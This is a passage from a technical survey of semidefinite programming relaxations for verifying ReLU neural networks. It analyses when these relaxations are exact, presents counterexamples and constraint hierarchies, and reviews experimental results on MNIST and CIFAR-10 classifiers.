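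$$\frac3{\sqrt2}\approx2.121 .$$

The relaxation reaches this value. Let the two input vectors be perpendicular to each other and to $\mathbf e$, each with length $1/\sqrt2$. Then all three vectors $\mathbf p_i$ have length $1/\sqrt2$. Place each of the six output vectors at the highest point of its ball,

$$\mathbf z=\tfrac12\Big(\pm\mathbf p_i+\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\,\mathbf e\Big).$$

Each of the six vectors has a coordinate of $1/(2\sqrt2)$ along $\mathbf e$, and these coordinates add up to $3/\sqrt2 \approx 2.121$. The gap is therefore about 0.121, and no optimal matrix has rank one. DeepSDP is the dual of this relaxation, so by weak duality its bound is also at least 2.121.

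The pairwise constraints of DeepSDP do not rule out the solution above. It satisfies all of them because the difference between any two output vectors is exactly half the difference between the corresponding input vectors.

The mistake is in the proof of Lemma 5.5, which holds some coefficients fixed although they depend on the variables. The conditions for a stationary point in the example show why such a step can fail. They are

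$$\sum_kM_{jk}\,\mathbf x_k=2\lambda\,\mathbf x_j,\qquad M=\sum_{i=1}^3\frac{a_ia_i^\top}{\|\mathbf p_i\|},$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier of the disc constraint. If $M$ were a fixed matrix and only one direction had the eigenvalue $2\lambda$, the vectors $\mathbf x_1$ and $\mathbf x_2$ would have to lie on one line. But $M$ changes with the lengths $\|\mathbf p_i\|$. At the relaxed optimum it is a multiple of the identity, for which every direction is an eigenvector, so the input vectors can be perpendicular.

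### The ball problem contains MaxCut

The counterexample comes from a smaller version of a general obstacle. Maximising $\sum_i|a_i^\top x|$ over the unit ball is NP-hard, by a short reduction from MaxCut. Give the network one input for each edge of a graph, and choose a direction for each edge. For vertex $i$, let $a_i$ have entry $1$ for each edge that leaves $i$, entry $-1$ for each edge that enters it, and zeros elsewhere. As before,

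$$\max_{\|x\|\le1}\sum_i|a_i^\top x|=\max_{s_i=\pm1}\Big\|\sum_is_ia_i\Big\| .$$

The entry of $\sum_is_ia_i$ for an edge from $i$ to $j$ is $s_i-s_j$. It is $\pm2$ if the edge runs between the two groups and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore

$$2\sqrt{\text{MaxCut}} .$$

If Theorem 5.6 were true, we could determine MaxCut in polynomial time by solving the relaxation accurately enough. So unless P = NP, adding constraints cannot make the theorem true while keeping the relaxation solvable in polynomial time.

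If unit vectors replace the signs $s_i$, the same calculation gives the relaxed value $2\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the optimal value of the standard MaxCut relaxation. For a triangle, MaxCut is 2 and $m = \tfrac94$. The three vectors $a_i$ have length $\sqrt2$ and lie in a plane at 120° to one another. Reversing one of them, which does not change its absolute value, and dividing all three by $\sqrt2$ gives the directions in the counterexample.

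Three is the smallest number of directions for which the relaxation can fail to be tight. With two directions, the relaxed and exact values both equal the largest length of $s_1a_1+s_2a_2$, whatever the angle between $a_1$ and $a_2$.

Some ball problems with one hidden layer have tight relaxations. For a single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a^\top x+b)$ whose input lies in a ball with centre $\hat x$ and radius $r$, in any number of dimensions, the vector representing $a^\top x+b$ ranges over a ball with centre $(a^\top\hat x+b)\mathbf e$ and radius $\|a\|r$. The one-dimensional result then applies, so the relaxation gives the exact largest output whenever $a^\top\hat x+b\ge-\tfrac12\|a\|r$.

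### The exact case in SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN is a verifier that replaces each layer of ReLUs with a linear lower bound and combines these bounds across the network. For the case in which the ReLU acts directly on the input, Chiu and colleagues look for the largest constant $h$ such that

$$c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\ge g^\top x+h\quad\text{whenever }\|x\|\le\rho .$$

The weight matrix is the identity, so each neuron reads its own input. There are no biases, and the ball is centred at zero. Theorem 5.3 gives the exact answer for every choice of $c$ and $g$:

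$$\min_{\|x\|\le\rho}\;c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-g^\top x=-\rho\,\big\|\min\{c-g,\;g,\;0\}\big\|_2 ,$$

where the minimum on the right applies entry by entry.

The proof treats the coordinates separately. Moving $x_i$ up from zero changes the objective by $c_i-g_i$ per unit, and moving it down changes the objective by $g_i$ per unit. Let $m_i$ be the smaller of these rates, or 0 if neither is negative. The problem is then to minimise $\sum_im_iy_i$ over nonnegative distances $y_i$ with $\|y\|\le\rho$. The minimum is $-\rho\|m\|$, attained by a $y$ proportional to $-m$.

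The dual of the relaxation reaches the same value. After optimising all but one of its multipliers, Chiu and colleagues are left with

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;-\frac12\left(\lambda\rho^2+\frac{\|m\|^2}{\lambda}\right),$$

whose maximum is also $-\rho\|m\|$. This proves value tightness. It does not establish uniqueness, and the solution is not always unique. The sum of absolute values $\sum_i|x_i|$ has many maximisers on the ball, for example, because changing the sign of a coordinate leaves the sum unchanged.

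Theorem 5.3 improves on the older method, which bounds each neuron separately. For $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ on the unit disc with slopes $g=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, the older method encloses the disc in a square and obtains $h=-1$. The theorem gives $h=-1/\sqrt2$, the best constant for those slopes.

The theorem covers sums of absolute values, because $|x_i|=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-x_i$. This is consistent with the three-direction counterexample. With identity weights, the directions $a_i$ are the coordinate axes, which are perpendicular to each other. The counterexample uses three directions in a plane, which cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so each input affects several absolute values. The relaxation can then divide the squared length of the input vectors among the three directions in a way that no actual input can.

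The theorem also applies to any layer whose weight vectors are perpendicular to one another, because rotating a ball centred at zero does not change it. For example, the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ have perpendicular weight vectors, and the exact and relaxed maximums of their sum on the unit disc are both 2. The argument does not apply to the box $[-1,1]^2$, which a rotation can change, and there the same network has a gap of about 0.41.

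Exactness can also fail when the ball is not centred at zero. For example, the margin $t+\tfrac34x-z$ has a gap on the interval $[-1,3]$, which is a ball of radius 2 around 1. For a nonzero centre, Chiu and colleagues prove only that their bound is valid. In a deep network, the inputs to later layers rarely fill a ball centred at zero, so Theorem 5.3 does not imply that SDP-CROWN's bound for the whole network is exact.

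## Constraints that bring the relaxation to the exact value

A constraint is redundant in the exact problem if every run of the network satisfies it. Adding such a constraint doesn't change the exact value, but it can tighten the relaxation by excluding lifted matrices that don't come from runs.

Example C, which maximises $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ over $[-3,0.5]$, needs only one added constraint. The true output always lies between 0 and 0.5, so $z(0.5-z)\ge0$. After lifting, this becomes $Z\le0.5z$. Positive semidefiniteness gives $Z\ge z^2$, so $z^2\le0.5z$ and therefore $z\le0.5$, which is the exact maximum and closes the gap of 0.1125.

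The optimal matrix is now also unique and has rank one. If $z=0.5$, then $Z$ must be 0.25, so $\mathbf z$ lies on the line through $\mathbf e$. The ReLU equation $Z=Y$ then gives $x=0.5$, and the input bound gives $X=0.25$.

The plain linear bound $z\le0.5$ closes the gap too, but it leaves many optimal matrices, with $x$ anywhere from $-1$ to $0.5$. One of them is

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&-1&\tfrac12\\-1&4&1\\\tfrac12&1&1\end{bmatrix},$$

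which has rank two. Its extracted input is $-1$, where the real neuron outputs 0. Both constraints make the relaxation tight in value, but only the quadratic one satisfies Zhang's definition.

### Constraints on one neuron at a time

The same quadratic bound works for any hidden neuron. If the neuron's input lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output lies between 0 and $u$, and the lifted bound is

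$$Z\le uz .$$

In the vector picture, this confines $\mathbf z$ to a ball whose diameter runs from the origin to $u\,\mathbf e$. This excludes long output vectors, which matters most in deep networks. A looser $u$ makes the constraint weaker. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls tight intermediate bounds critical for SDP relaxations of deep networks, but notes that computing them with the same SDP takes too long.

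The quadratic bound does not close every gap. For the margin $t+\tfrac34x-z$ on $[-1,3]$, the relaxed optimum has $z=\tfrac54$ and $Z=\tfrac52$. This point satisfies the bound, which allows $Z$ up to $\tfrac{15}4$, so the gap of $\tfrac18$ remains.

Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021) proposed a remedy in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*. They added the top edge of the linear programming triangle to the SDP:

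$$z\le\frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

At $x=\tfrac12$ this limits $z$ to $\tfrac98$, which closes the gap. Together with $z\ge0$ and $z\ge x$, the cut leaves exactly the triangle of averages of the neuron's actual input-output pairs $(x,z)$, so the relaxation of a single neuron becomes exact for every linear objective.

The cut also enforces the input bounds. Combined with $z\ge0$ it implies $x\ge l$, and combined with $z\ge x$ it implies $x\le u$. Brown and colleagues point out a less obvious effect, which is that the cut can exclude averages of input–output pairs that obey the ReLU but lie outside the interval. Suppose $l=-1$ and $u=1$, and average the correct pairs at $x=-2$ and $x=2$. The result has $x=0$ and $z=1$, which violates the cut because $z$ can be at most $\tfrac12$ there. An SDP can't impose the interval on each part of a matrix separately, so the cut has to exclude such mixtures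 through their average.

### Constraints on pairs of neurons

Neither of these constraints helps with the earlier network of two neurons,

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

whose largest sum on $[-1,1]^2$ is 2 but whose relaxed maximum is $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$. At the relaxed optimum each output is about 1.21, while the triangle allows 1.5. Each squared output is about 1.71, while the quadratic bound allows 2.41. The trouble lies in how the neurons fit together.

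To describe it, split each neuron's input into a positive part $p=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and a negative part $q=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Then $x=p-q$, both parts are nonnegative, and $pq=0$. In this notation, the constraint that DeepSDP imposes on each pair of neurons becomes

$$p_1q_2+p_2q_1\ge0 .$$

Brown and colleagues treat this as equivalent to requiring $p_1q_2\ge0$ and $p_2q_1\ge0$ separately, which is correct for runs. In a lifted matrix, however, a positive entry for one product can offset a negative entry for the other, so the separate constraints can be stricter. Neither version excludes the relaxed optimum here, because both products equal $\tfrac12$ there.

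The product of the two negative parts is different. At the relaxed optimum,

$$q_1q_2=\tfrac12(1-\sqrt2)\approx-0.207,$$

although two nonnegative numbers cannot have a negative product. Requiring $q_1q_2\ge0$ excludes this matrix, and since it was the only optimal one, the bound must improve.

The reformulation-linearisation technique multiplies two valid linear inequalities and lifts the result. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022) combined such products with the SDP in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*. Ma and Sojoudi (2020) had earlier concluded in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* that these products only add computing time. They proved this for the square of $z-x\ge0$ for a single neuron, which is redundant because it only requires the vector $\mathbf z-\mathbf x$ to have a nonnegative squared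 length. They left out products between different neurons, such as $q_1q_2\ge0$.

### The completely positive formulation

Brown and colleagues show what a complete list of products would look like, rather than adding them one family at a time. In three steps, they construct a convex program that always has the exact value.

First, they split every input and every neuron into $p$ and $q$ as above. Each layer becomes a linear equation, $p-q=Wp_{\text{prev}}+b$, where $p_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous layer's output (for the first layer, the input). A nonnegative slack variable turns each input inequality into an equation. All the unknowns are now nonnegative, and the only nonlinear constraints are $pq=0$.

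The second step is to lift the problem to a matrix. Let $\lambda$ be the vector of all the unknowns, and let $M$ be the matrix whose entries stand for the products of the entries of $(1,\lambda)$. The lifted problem includes each linear equation $a^\top\lambda=\beta$ and its square, $(a^\top\lambda)^2=\beta^2$. Both are linear in $M$, and so is the requirement that the entry for each $pq$ be zero.

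Third, they require $M$ to be completely positive, which means that it has a factorisation

$$M=\sum_k v_kv_k^\top,\qquad v_k=(\xi_k,\lambda_k)\ge0,$$

in which no vector has a negative entry.

Brown and colleagues prove exactness by citing a general theorem of Burer from 2009, but a direct argument is short. The top left entry of $M$ is 1, so $\sum_k\xi_k^2=1$. For each linear equation, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

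$$\beta^2=\Big(\sum_k\xi_k\,a^\top\lambda_k\Big)^2\le\sum_k\xi_k^2\,\sum_k(a^\top\lambda_k)^2=\beta^2 .$$

Equality forces $a^\top\lambda_k=\beta\,\xi_k$ for every $k$, so each part satisfies the equation by itself, not just on average. This step requires the squared copies. The entry for $pq$ is a sum of nonnegative products $p_kq_k$ that equals zero, so each product is zero. When $\xi_k>0$, dividing $\lambda_k$ by $\xi_k$ therefore gives an actual run of the network. A part with $\xi_k=0$ must be zero, because otherwise it would describe a direction in which the inputs could move forever, and the input set is bounded.

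Every feasible matrix is thus a weighted average of runs, with weights $\xi_k^2$, so its objective value cannot be below the exact minimum. An optimal matrix is an average of worst-case runs only.

The Cauchy–Schwarz step also works for an ordinary positive semidefinite matrix, but the step with $pq$ fails because the parts may then have entries of both signs, so their products can cancel.

Equality of the optimal values does not depend on the rank of an optimal matrix. Brown and colleagues give a network with three hidden layers that computes $-(|x_1|+|x_2|)$ on $[-1,1]^2$ and attains its minimum of $-2$ at all four corners. They solved a relaxation of the completely positive program numerically, obtained $-2.0002$, and found a nonnegative factorisation of the solution into four parts, one for each corner. (The squares of the four printed values of $\xi_k$ add up to 0.94 instead of 1, so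 at least one value seems to be a misprint.) The equally weighted average of the corners is the centre of the square, where the network's output is 0, its maximum. A verifier that used only the extracted input would therefore miss all four worst cases, but the factorisation lists them.

The completely positive program is the clearest case for defining tightness by value. It is an exact reformulation of the verification problem, but it has many optimal matrices whenever more than one input attains the worst case, so it would count as loose under Zhang's definition.

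The program is still NP-hard to solve. Its objective is linear and the number of its linear constraints grows only polynomially with the network, so a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for exact verification. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring the matrix to have a nonnegative factorisation. Zhang and colleagues note that even testing whether a given matrix has one is NP-hard. Without an efficient way to test this, the program's convexity does not make it easy to solve.

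### The doubly nonnegative relaxation

A completely positive matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. The doubly nonnegative relaxation keeps these two properties but drops the requirement that the matrix have a nonnegative factorisation. For matrices with at most four rows, the relaxation is exact, because every such matrix with both properties is completely positive. With five or more rows, some matrices have both properties but are not completely positive.

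This relaxation contains the repairs from the start of the section. Take a single neuron on $[l,u]$. Its positive part $p$ and the slack $u-x$ are both nonnegative, so the entry for their product must be too:

$$0\le p(u-x)=up-p^2 ,$$

where $px=p^2$ because $pq=0$. This is the quadratic bound $Z\le uz$ that repaired example C. In the same way, $q(x-l)\ge0$ gives $q^2\le|l|\,q$. Now let $y=p/u+q/|l|$. Since $pq=0$, the two bounds give $y^2\le y$ for the lifted entries, and positive semidefiniteness then gives $y\le1$. Writing $q=p-x$ turns $y\le1$ into the triangle cut of Batten and colleagues. The derivation extends to every neuron in the first hidden layer if interval arithmetic supplies $l$ and $u$.

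Brown and colleagues prove a general version for products of linear inequalities. If two inequalities are written as equalities with slack variables, and the relaxation also includes the squares of those equalities, then the product of the inequalities holds automatically, so adding it as a constraint does not tighten the relaxation.

For a minimisation problem the bounds come in the order

$$\text{canonical}\;\le\;\text{doubly nonnegative}\;\le\;\text{completely positive}\;=\;\text{exact}.$$

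In deep networks, the first inequality is guaranteed if both relaxations contain the same bounds on hidden neurons. But Brown and colleagues' basic version has no such bounds, and the derivation above gives them only for the first layer.

Brown and colleagues found the doubly nonnegative relaxation often exact on small random networks. It isn't always exact, as a hand calculation for the two-neuron network shows. With rows for $1$, $x_1$, $x_2$, $z_1$ and $z_2$, the matrix

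$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0.92&0&1.08&1.08\\0.92&1&0&1.0704&1.0704\\0&0&1&0.84&-0.84\\1.08&1.0704&0.84&1.9104&0.4992\\1.08&1.0704&-0.84&0.4992&1.9104\end{bmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite. The negative entries are allowed, because they involve $x_2$, which can itself be negative. If one splits $x_1$ into $\tfrac12(1+x_1)$ and $\tfrac12(1-x_1)$, splits $x_2$ likewise, and works out all the products of parts and slacks, none is negative. For example, $q_1q_2=0.0384$. The matrix gives $z_1+z_2=2.16$. The doubly nonnegative bound therefore lies between 2.16 and the canonical 2.41, while the exact maximum is 2.

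Nonnegativity constraints do not always reduce the gap. In the earlier counterexample with three directions on the unit disc, the relaxed optimum already has nonnegative products between all the positive and negative parts, so adding the constraints leaves the gap at 0.121. Brown and colleagues' exactness theorem does not cover this problem because it assumes an input set with flat sides, which the disc does not have.

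### Higher levels of the hierarchy

The doubly nonnegative relaxation is the lowest level of a hierarchy that Parrilo introduced in 2000. It is easiest to explain through dual certificates. A certificate for the canonical relaxation contains a term $v^\top Sv$, and $S$ must be positive semidefinite so that this term is never negative. Once all the unknowns are nonnegative, $S$ only has to be copositive, meaning that $v^\top Sv\ge0$ for every $v\ge0$.

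Copositivity is hard to test, so Parrilo replaces it with a stronger condition that an SDP can check. Substituting $v_i=y_i^2$ turns $v^\top Sv$ into a polynomial in $y$ that must be nonnegative everywhere, and the stronger condition requires this polynomial to be a sum of squares. This is level zero, where $S$ is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. Level $r$ requires the polynomial multiplied by $(\sum_iy_i^2)^r$ to be a sum of squares. Each level includes all the certificates of the previous level and usually some new ones, and the bounds converge to the exact value as $r$ grows.

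The problem size grows quickly. For the MNIST classifier with 200 ReLUs, splitting the inputs and neurons and adding a slack for each side of the input box increases the lifted matrix from 986 rows to 3,537, with about six million nonnegativity constraints. Level one would need 3,537 positive semidefinite matrices of that size and about seven billion more inequalities. Brown and colleagues suggest hierarchies that need less computation because they replace positive semidefiniteness with conditions based on diagonal dominance.

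Work since 2025 has taken two directions. In one, Zhang and colleagues keep the level-zero relaxation and use a low-rank factorisation to reduce the computation it needs. Brown and colleagues had found this relaxation usually tighter than DeepSDP and the triangle-cut relaxation of Batten and colleagues on small random networks. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues do not show whether it remains exact on large trained networks.

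Chiu and colleagues instead start from SDP-CROWN, which scales well but encloses each layer's possible inputs in a box and an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. Take two neurons with inputs $x_1$ and $x_1+0.1x_2$, where $(x_1,x_2)$ lies in the unit disc. Their inputs never differ by more than 0.1, but the box and ellipsoid together allow a difference of about 2. Their 2026 method restores the limit of 0.1 by requiring the neurons' inputs to have the form $Wx+b$ for some $x$ in the previous layer's enclosure. The canonical relaxation already has this information because its lifted matrix includes both layers. The new method recovers part of it without solving a large SDP, by replacing a dense semidefinite condition with scaled diagonal dominance, though this replacement adds some looseness.

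### Constraints that aim at low rank

All the constraints so far target the value. Ma and Sojoudi target the rank. In this part, let $x$ stand for all the network's variables and $X$ for the matrix of their products. The exact problem has $X=xx^\top$, while the relaxation keeps only $X\succeq xx^\top$. The missing half says that, for every direction $\phi$,

$$\phi^\top X\phi\le(\phi^\top x)^2 .$$

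This constraint isn't convex. If $\phi^\top x$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, though, a chord of the parabola gives a linear substitute,

$$\phi^\top X\phi\le(\alpha+\beta)\,\phi^\top x-\alpha\beta ,$$

which is the familiar input bound in a general direction. Ma and Sojoudi divide the range into equal pieces with one chord each. Every run satisfies the chord for its own piece, and more pieces follow the parabola more closely.

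The algorithm solves the relaxation and takes the directions in which $X-xx^\top$ is largest. For each direction, it uses a linear program to search for a linear inequality that holds on all the pieces but excludes the current solution. It adds any inequalities it finds and solves the relaxation again. The bound never gets worse, but the number of pieces and rounds needed can grow exponentially.

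Ma and Sojoudi also claim that with enough pieces such a cut exists whenever $X$ differs from $xx^\top$. The midpoint of example B is a counterexample. It is the average of two runs, so every linear inequality that holds for both runs holds for it too, and no cut can remove it. This doesn't affect the bound in example B, because the relaxation is already exact there. But their proof that the bounds converge to the exact value relies on this claim, so the proof is incomplete.

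Lower rank and a better value can come apart in their experiments as well. As a stand-in for rank they use the trace gap, $\mathrm{tr}(X)-x^\top x$, which is zero exactly when the lifted matrix has rank one. On classifiers with ten hidden layers for the Iris data, a small standard set of flower measurements, they compared three methods:

| Method | Average trace gap | Inputs certified |
|---|---|---|
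| Canonical relaxation | 31.15 | 0% |
| Chord cuts | 27.09 | 80% |
| Penalty on the trace gap in one direction | 20.42 | 0% |

The penalty method came closest to rank one but certified no inputs. The trace gap adds up the slack in every direction, including directions that do not affect the margin, so a method can reduce the gap a lot without improving the bound. The chord cuts removed less slack overall, but they removed enough in the directions that affect the margin to certify most of the inputs.

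## How tightness has been measured in experiments

Testing value tightness, as Azuma and colleagues define it, requires the exact optimal value, which usually can't be computed in practice. Most experimenters have therefore measured something else. Some check the rank of the matrix a solver returns. Others compare the number of images a verifier certifies with the number still classified correctly under attack. Direct comparisons with exact values exist only for small networks.

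### The rank of the returned matrix

In 2020, Zhang tested his theory on the attack problem in which the last hidden layer's outputs must come within a radius $\rho$ of a target. He trained two networks on MNIST images: a fully connected network with three layers of 50 neurons, on images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and a convolutional network with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons, on full-size images. He took the first one, two or more layers of each network and solved 1,000 instances per setting over a range of radii. Each instance started from an image outside the training set and used the network's output on the previous image as the target, so some input was certain to reach it.

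Zhang counted a matrix as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest. For the convolutional network, the matrix met this threshold in 100 per cent of cases over one layer and in 0 per cent over two or more. The 100 per cent figure probably does not cover every radius, since he also reports that the solver did worse at very small and very large radii, partly for numerical reasons. Over a single layer, the relaxation was most likely to fail at intermediate radii.

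The solver determines which definition of tightness this test addresses. For the fully connected network, Zhang used an interior-point method, so a pass supports unique rank-one tightness. The relaxation of the convolutional network was too large for this method, so he used a low-rank factorisation with two columns. That algorithm can stop at a rank-one solution even when other solutions exist, so a pass supports only value tightness. It can also get stuck at a local minimum, so a failure doesn't prove that the relaxation is loose. Local minima don't affect the fully connected results, where the relaxation was also generally loose over several layers.

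The threshold of 1,000 is also more lenient than it looks. A hand calculation with one input shows why. The matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&10\\10&110\end{bmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues of about 110.9 and 0.09, a ratio of about 1,230, so it passes. But $X-x^2=10$, which puts the input vector about 18 degrees off the line through $\mathbf e$. A relaxed neuron reading this input could output 10.24 instead of 10. The ratio is large mainly because the input is large compared with the 1 in the corner. Zhang's matrices contain whole images and their activations, so a ratio above 1,000 does not by itself guarantee a negligible error.

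A more basic worry is that a relaxation can have the exact value and still fail the test because two inputs tie. In Zhang's problem this should be rare. Write the relaxed squared distance as $\|\hat x\|^2+\varphi(\hat x)$, where

$$\varphi(\hat x)=\min_G\;\mathrm{tr}(X)-2\hat x^\top x .$$

The constraints on $G$ do not involve the starting image $\hat x$, so $\varphi$ is a minimum of linear functions of $\hat x$ and is therefore concave. A concave function is differentiable at almost every point, and wherever $\varphi$ is differentiable, its gradient equals $-2x$ for any optimal matrix with extracted input $x$. So at almost every $\hat x$, all optimal matrices share the same $x$, and therefore the same $\mathrm{tr}(X)$.

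If the gap is zero, one optimal matrix is the rank-one matrix of a nearest valid input, for which $\mathrm{tr}(X)=\|x\|^2$. The same equation must hold for every other optimal matrix, so the input vectors all lie on the line through $\mathbf e$. The neurons' vectors then lie on that line too, and the solution is unique. Value tightness and unique rank-one tightness therefore coincide in this problem for almost every starting image. Because pixel values are rounded, a tie is still possible, but it would be a coincidence. Zhang's choice of definition is thus unlikely to explain the failures over several layers.

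The argument depends on the distance objective and doesn't carry over to the usual margin problem.

In a second experiment, Zhang approximated the usual attack problem by replacing the half-space of misclassified outputs with balls of increasing radius inside it. The network had one layer of 50 neurons. He compared the relaxed distance with the actual distance from $\hat x$ to the extracted input. The difference between their squares is $\mathrm{tr}(X)-\|x\|^2$, so the comparison again tests whether the solution is rank one and does not compare the relaxation with the exact optimum. The two distances agreed for radii from 0.07 to 0.4 and from 60 upwards, but differed between 0.4 and 60. Below 0.07 the relaxation had no feasible matrix, which proves that no input reaches the target ball.

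Between 0.4 and 60, the extracted input was closer to the original image than the relaxed bound allows for any valid solution, so it must have missed the target ball. It still fooled the classifier in every case, which shows that a loose relaxation can produce a working attack.

### Certified images and attacks

In 2023, Chiu and Zhang compared verifiers by how many images each could prove robust. They used three MNIST classifiers from earlier work, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and allowed perturbations of bounded Euclidean length. One network was trained normally, one adversarially, and one against a linear programming bound. They ran their low-rank SDP verifier with and without bounds on the hidden neurons. They compared it with the best available linear relaxation and with α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that repeatedly splits the problem into cases and was limited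 to 300 seconds. They used a gradient-based attack to get an upper limit on the number of robust images.

The table shows how many of 1,000 images each method certified at the smallest and largest radius for each network.

| Training | Radius | Attack limit | SDP, hidden bounds | SDP, no hidden bounds | Branch and bound | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 757 | 672 | 209 |
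| Adversarial | 1.5 | 471 | 411 | 392 | 248 | 11 |
| Against a linear bound | 1.0 | 755 | 730 | 708 | 641 | 411 |
| Against a linear bound | 1.5 | 505 | 391 | 350 | 316 | 23 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 911 | 866 | 797 | 728 |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 381 | 187 | 124 | 37 |

The paper's main result, in the first row, is that its method certified 76.2 per cent of the images. Branch and bound certified 67.2 per cent and the linear relaxation 20.9 per cent, while attacks set an upper limit of 77.4 per cent. Chiu and Zhang call these figures accuracies. They write in the text that all 1,000 images were correctly classified, but in the table's caption only that they were the first 1,000. If the text is right, the accuracy over all test images would be slightly lower. The branch-and-bound figure also depends on the time limit, because that method could in principle settle every image.

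These numbers show that the verifier seldom fails to reach a verdict on this network at this radius, but not that the relaxation is exact on any image, because a positive bound can lie well below the true margin. For the 12 images that make up the difference between 762 and 774, it is not known whether a stronger attack would succeed or the bound is too low.

The experiment isn't evidence that the solution matrix has rank one either. The factorisation used up to ten columns, so the matrix could have had a higher rank, and the reported bound was computed from the multipliers, not from the matrix.

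On the adversarially trained network, the number of undecided images rises from 12 to 60 as the radius grows from 1.0 to 1.5. The relaxation probably becomes looser, but the higher count doesn't prove it, because a larger radius also brings more margins close to zero, and even a constant gap would then leave more images undecided.

The table also shows that bounds on hidden neurons, whose value Ueda and colleagues doubted, help substantially for at least one network. They more than double the count of images for the ordinarily trained network at radius 0.7, from 187 to 381, but add only five for the adversarially trained network at radius 1.0.

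Chiu and Zhang come closer to measuring the gap in a second experiment. They paired each of the first ten correctly classified test images with its nine wrong classes, giving 90 problems. At each radius, they plotted the average lower bound from the relaxation and the average margin found by the attack. The exact minimum lies between the two values in every problem, so the average relaxation gap is at most the distance between the curves. They report that the curves stay close for as long as the attack's average margin is positive. This is evidence that the gap is small on average at those radii, but it doesn't show on how many of the 90 problems the bound was exact. Reporting the difference for each problem would give an upper limit on each problem's gap.

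### Larger networks

Chiu and colleagues used the same measure in 2025 to test SDP-CROWN on much larger networks. They took 200 images per network from MNIST or CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The largest network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. They compared SDP-CROWN with several branch-and-bound verifiers and with a simple Lipschitz bound, which finds the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input and multiplies these factors together.

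The table gives the percentage of images that are both correctly classified and certified. The branch-and-bound column shows the best of three such methods.

| Network | Attack limit | SDP-CROWN | Branch and bound | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 32.5 | 41 | 29 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 84.5 | 81.5 | 19.5 | 77.5 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 84 | 79.5 | 0 | 77 |
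| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 52.5 | 43.5 | 18 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 72.5 | 63.5 | 6 | 47.5 |

Chiu and Zhang's SDP verifier could be run only on the fully connected network. There it certified 53 per cent of the images (106), just below the attack limit of 54 per cent (108), while SDP-CROWN certified 32.5 per cent (65). SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds per image and the SDP verifier about 18 minutes. SDP-CROWN was well short of the SDP verifier's tightness on this network, although the paper's abstract describes its tightness as approaching that of computationally intensive SDP methods.

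On the large CIFAR-10 network, 9 per cent of the images remain undecided. SDP-CROWN's linear bounds lose information between layers, so its shortfall may have little to do with the canonical relaxation. The 9 per cent therefore does not measure how loose that relaxation would be on this network.

The networks were also unusually favourable to verification, because Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them to have a small Lipschitz bound. On the two convolutional MNIST networks, that bound alone comes within about seven percentage points of the attack limit. The large CIFAR-10 network was tested at a radius of 8/255, a third of the radius for the other CIFAR-10 networks, so its higher percentages don't mean that larger networks are easier to verify.

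### Comparison with exact solutions

A mixed-integer solver can compute the exact optimal value for a small network. A binary variable represents whether each neuron is on or off. The solver searches the combinations, using bounds to rule out groups of them, until its best solution and best bound agree within a tolerance.

In 2022, Brown and colleagues used this approach on 100 randomly generated networks, each with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output. They drew every weight and bias uniformly from $[-1,1]$. The inputs ranged over the box $[-1,0.1]^2$, and both the mixed-integer solver and the SDP solver had a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. They then removed constraints from the doubly nonnegative relaxation one group at a time and measured the relative error.

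Removing the linear input constraints increased the error least, and some relaxations stayed exact. Without the requirement that the matrix entries be nonnegative, the relative error was between 243 and 51,000. Without the squared copies of the network's linear equations, it was between 63 and 40,000. The canonical relaxation lacks both groups of constraints, but its errors are different because it has bounds on the neurons that partly make up for them. A relative error also becomes very large when the exact minimum is near zero.

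In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended this test to more network sizes, keeping the input box and the random weights. One series of networks has a single hidden layer of varying width, and another has two outputs and a varying number of hidden layers with four neurons each. For each configuration, they drew 100 networks and compared three values: the canonical relaxation, the doubly nonnegative relaxation solved by a factorisation with two columns, and the exact minimum from a mixed-integer solver. They counted a difference of at most $10^{-4}$ as a match.

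On the base network with ten hidden neurons, the low-rank method matched the exact value in 95 per cent of cases. Across the configurations, it found the relaxation's own optimum in 84 to 100 per cent of queries, a range that measures the method's success rather than the relaxation's tightness. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances in the whole study, so the method must have failed to solve it for at least three of the five base networks without a match. The canonical relaxation became steadily looser as the networks grew wider or deeper.

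This yardstick tests value tightness up to a tolerance, not Zhang's stricter definition.

A match without a certificate doesn't prove that the relaxation is exact, and the choice of starting point adds to this concern. The solver starts from a real run of the network at the centre of the input box. If the second column of the factor starts at zero, all first derivatives with respect to it are zero, because it enters the problem only through products of its own entries. A method that used only gradients would never move that column, and the search would then be an ordinary attack on the network.

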